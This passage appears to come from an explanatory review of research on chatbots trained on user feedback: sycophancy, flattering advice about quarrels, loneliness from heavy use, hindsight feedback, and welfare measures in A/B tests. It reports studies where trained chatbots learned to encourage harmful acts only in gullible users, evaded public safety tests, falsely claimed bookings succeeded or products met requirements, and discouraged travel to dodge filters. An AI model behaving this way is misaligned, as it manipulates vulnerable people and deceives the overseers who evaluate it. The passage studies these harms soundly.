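At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a difficult truth, so they divided the users into two groups. Descriptions of the susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while those of the others implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It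 could still learn this when the descriptions did not say outright that the users were gullible.

The chatbot could learn to treat susceptible users differently without losing approval from the others, so being rare did not protect them. Their rarity did make the problem harder to find. If 2% of users were susceptible and every conversation with them went wrong, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain two bad ones on average, and none 13% of the time. After training with that share of susceptible users, the chatbot scored the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

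The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the public tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Second, they used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter did not reliably catch this subtler tactic.

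When the researchers asked a trained chatbot to reason before replying, it usually justified encouraging a harmful act as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply, so these justifications are weak evidence of anything like intent. But a developer who checked the reasoning for openly harmful aims would usually find none.

Simulation cannot show how common these problems are among real people. Williams and colleagues wrote the susceptibility into the simulated users' instructions, so their results show what training does if such users exist and can be recognised from their conversation. Real people may be harder to recognise and give noisier ratings, and many never rate a reply at all. The researchers also call the setup for risky advice unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. Real-world trials would have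 been expensive and perhaps unethical. The researchers cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues as support from real evaluators, but later criticism has weakened the part about training.

The simulation also did not test a slow change in taste. The users in therapy-style talk already wanted encouragement, and conversations lasted only one or two turns. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The study is evidence that a chatbot can exploit an existing weakness, but not that it can create one, as the system in Bob's example does.

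### How flattering advice affects people

The best evidence from real people concerns advice about quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first compared 11 models with human advisers. On average, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than the advisers did. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

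The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, and preregistered them by recording their plans before seeing the data. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict adapted from the forum. They read an AI-written reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their behaviour, then wrote to the other person in the conflict. One of these experiments, with 804 people, also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. The other, with 801, varied whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI.

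In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a personal conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed half the chatbots to affirm the user's behaviour, and these did so about as often as leading commercial models. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes so that people's opinions could shift and the conversations would cause little distress.

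The table gives the estimated effect of affirming replies compared with disapproving ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
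| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Affirming replies made people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, yet people rated those replies higher and were keener to come back. The effects on belief and willingness were smaller but still clear in the live chat, the most realistic of the three experiments, where willingness to repair the relationship fell by about 10%. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

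A warm tone did not significantly change people's belief that they were right or their willingness to make amends. This suggests that the harm came from what the replies endorsed, not how friendly they sounded. People trusted advice less and rated it lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

In an exploratory analysis, affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Participants often described the affirming chatbots as "objective" or "fair". Someone who asks for an outside opinion and gets their own back may be worse off than if they had not asked.

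The experiments compared affirmation only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because they found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval, and they had no group without advice. The results therefore do not show how much flattery lowered people's willingness to make amends and how much disapproval raised it. The participants' own conflicts were also ambiguous by design, so some participants may have had good reason not to apologise.

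The researchers measured intentions soon after the conversation, not what people did in the following weeks. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, but also evidence that people rarely adopt moral advice when the chatbot justifies it badly.

The higher ratings matter as much to the testing loop as the change in judgement. Developers who trained on these ratings would reward replies that made people less willing to repair their relationships, and under strong optimisation even a modest ratings advantage can make such replies routine. But a single conversation cannot show whether people want more flattery the longer they receive it.

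### Chatbot use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and engaging voice, and separately to personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use that disrupts a person's life.

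In the revised version of the paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more, whatever their condition, did worse on all four.

Only the comparison between assigned conditions was randomised. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, and daily averages ranged from about 1 minute to 28. Fang and colleagues accounted for each person's initial loneliness, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that people who were already lonely used the chatbot more. It does not rule out changes during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and so talked to the chatbot more.

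Fortune (2025) nevertheless reported that ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier. The MIT Media Lab distinguishes the trial from a parallel study that compared users' survey answers with features of their real conversations. That study can show which kinds of conversation go with which feelings, but not which causes the other.

The first version of the trial's paper, from March 2025, reported small benefits from voice. After an adjustment for how long people talked, those using either voice appeared less lonely and less dependent than those using text. But the assigned condition affected how long people talked. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for time therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, and these groups are no longer random.

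Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, holidays or the season could explain both changes. Participants also used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot, so the trial is weak evidence about people who spend hours with one.

Whether a chatbot appears to help also depends on what people would otherwise be doing. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned person. That comparison may not have been fair, because participants in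 the human group had briefly met face to face and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

The same review describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion app reported better emotional and general well-being than students who did not receive it. That is encouraging for a product built to support well-being, but a general chatbot trained to be engaging might not have the same effect. It is also unclear how much of the benefit would remain if the other students had received a different app.

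*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a less favourable pattern, in which sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. This route to harm is plausible, but people who are withdrawing from others for another reason may also turn to a companion. A statistical path linking companionship, social contact and well-being cannot by itself rule this out.

The findings conflict less than they seem to. A conversation with a chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening even if relying on such conversations for a year reduces contact with friends. A thumbs-up given that evening would reflect the relief but not the later loss of contact.

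### Asking people after they know the consequences

One way to avoid rewarding replies that people later regret is to wait before asking for a rating. Waiting is slow, so *RLHS* (2025) uses "hindsight simulation", which simulates the consequences of a reply and then collects feedback in light of them.

In its marketplace experiment, a chatbot advises shoppers. A shopper who wants an 8K screen will be pleased to hear that a product has one, and will find out whether this is true only after buying. When the researchers trained a model on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the advice fell sharply. The model learned to claim falsely that products met the shopper's requirements. With simulated hindsight, the real value rose throughout training, and the model learned to admit when a product lacked a feature.

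This is good evidence that the timing of feedback can matter, but the task suits the method because the simulation can reveal a mistake about a plain fact, such as whether a product has 8K resolution. To apply the method to a quarrel between sisters, developers would have to simulate how the other sister would react, and if the simulator got this wrong, it would mistrain the chatbot.

Developers could ask real users a month later instead of using the simulator, but those ratings might describe replies the chatbot no longer gives, since Meta's reward models went stale within about a month. Late ratings also come only from people who choose to answer. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 users are glad of the advice they received and 400 regret it. If half of the satisfied users answer but only a fifth of those with regrets do, 79% of the answers will be favourable.

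Delayed ratings also fail when the chatbot has changed the user. Bob gives the highest score of all at the end of the example. Someone who has lost a friend after bad advice might regret it, or might have become more certain that the friend was to blame. Developers could guard against this by recording at the start what a user hopes to gain, such as being less anxious in meetings, and later asking about that goal as well as about satisfaction. This would reveal any conflict between the user's progress towards the original goal and their satisfaction, but the developers would still have to decide which should count.

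### Measuring welfare in A/B tests

Companies could add a short questionnaire about loneliness, mood or time with friends to their A/B tests. The answers would give randomised evidence about welfare, unlike the correlation between heavy use and loneliness.

The samples needed would be large for a university but small for a big company. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, starting scores on the four-point loneliness scale had a standard deviation of 0.77. Each version would need about 1,900 users for a difference of 0.05 points between two versions to equal two standard errors. If the company also measured loneliness at the start, and those scores correlated at 0.85 with the final ones, each version would need only about 530. Fang and colleagues had about 327 people for each of text, neutral voice and engaging voice, so they could have missed a 0.05-point difference.

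The time needed is a bigger obstacle than the number of users. A company that normally tests a version for seven days would have to keep people on the same version for weeks to see a change in loneliness. It would also have to question people who had stopped using the chatbot, since an average can improve simply because some users leave, as with Meta's measure of depth.

An A/B test between two chatbots also can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) made that comparison in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* by assigning some people to use Replika, a popular companion app, and others to do an activity without AI. They also monitored whether people did their assigned activity each day.

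Ordinary win rates rise both when a chatbot improves and when its users get used to it, so detecting changes in taste requires a further measurement. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a suitable experiment, in which researchers randomly varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user and recorded people's preferences over 20 daily sessions. Differences on the first day can reflect tastes that people already had, but if the groups' ratings then move apart, exposure to the chatbot has probably caused the change. A company could adapt this design by showing both groups the same pair of replies at the beginning and end of a test.

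Goodhart's law applies to welfare measures too. A chatbot rewarded for high well-being scores might learn to persuade people that they were doing well. It would be safer to keep the well-being questionnaire out of the reward and use it to block bad releases. It would also help to ask about concrete events, such as how often someone met a friend that week, as well as feelings.

Fang and colleagues showed that such a test is feasible, but not that using one would give a company a better persona. Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will correct sycophancy unprompted, since users prefer it and return for it. They recommend that regulators require audits of a model's behaviour before release. These audits are quicker than waiting to see how users' lives change, but they cover only harms that researchers already know how to recognise.

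### Limiting the reward for time spent

A company could also stop rewarding a chatbot for keeping people talking. The simplest way is to leave time spent and message counts out of both the reward and release decisions. A milder way is to count use only up to a limit. If the limit were 30 minutes a day, a version that raised someone's daily use from 10 minutes to 20 would get credit, but one that raised it from one hour to two would get none.

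Either rule would reduce the company's revenue if longer use makes money. It would also discard useful information, since people often talk longer to a chatbot that is helping them learn a language or get through a difficult night. A limit on use would cut off everyone, including the people who were benefiting, while a limit on the metric would at least let them continue.

The limit would not remove every incentive to influence people. A chatbot could still earn good ratings by flattering them for ten minutes a day. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, most of the harmful behaviour appeared in conversations of one or two turns, with no reward for time spent.

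The correlation between heavy use and loneliness does not by itself justify a particular limit, because cutting use would help only if the use were causing the loneliness. A company could test this by randomly assigning some heavy users to see a suggestion to stop after 30 minutes. A few months later, it could compare their loneliness and contact with friends with those of heavy users who saw no suggestion. It would also have to check whether people who stopped talking to its chatbot went to see someone or opened another app.
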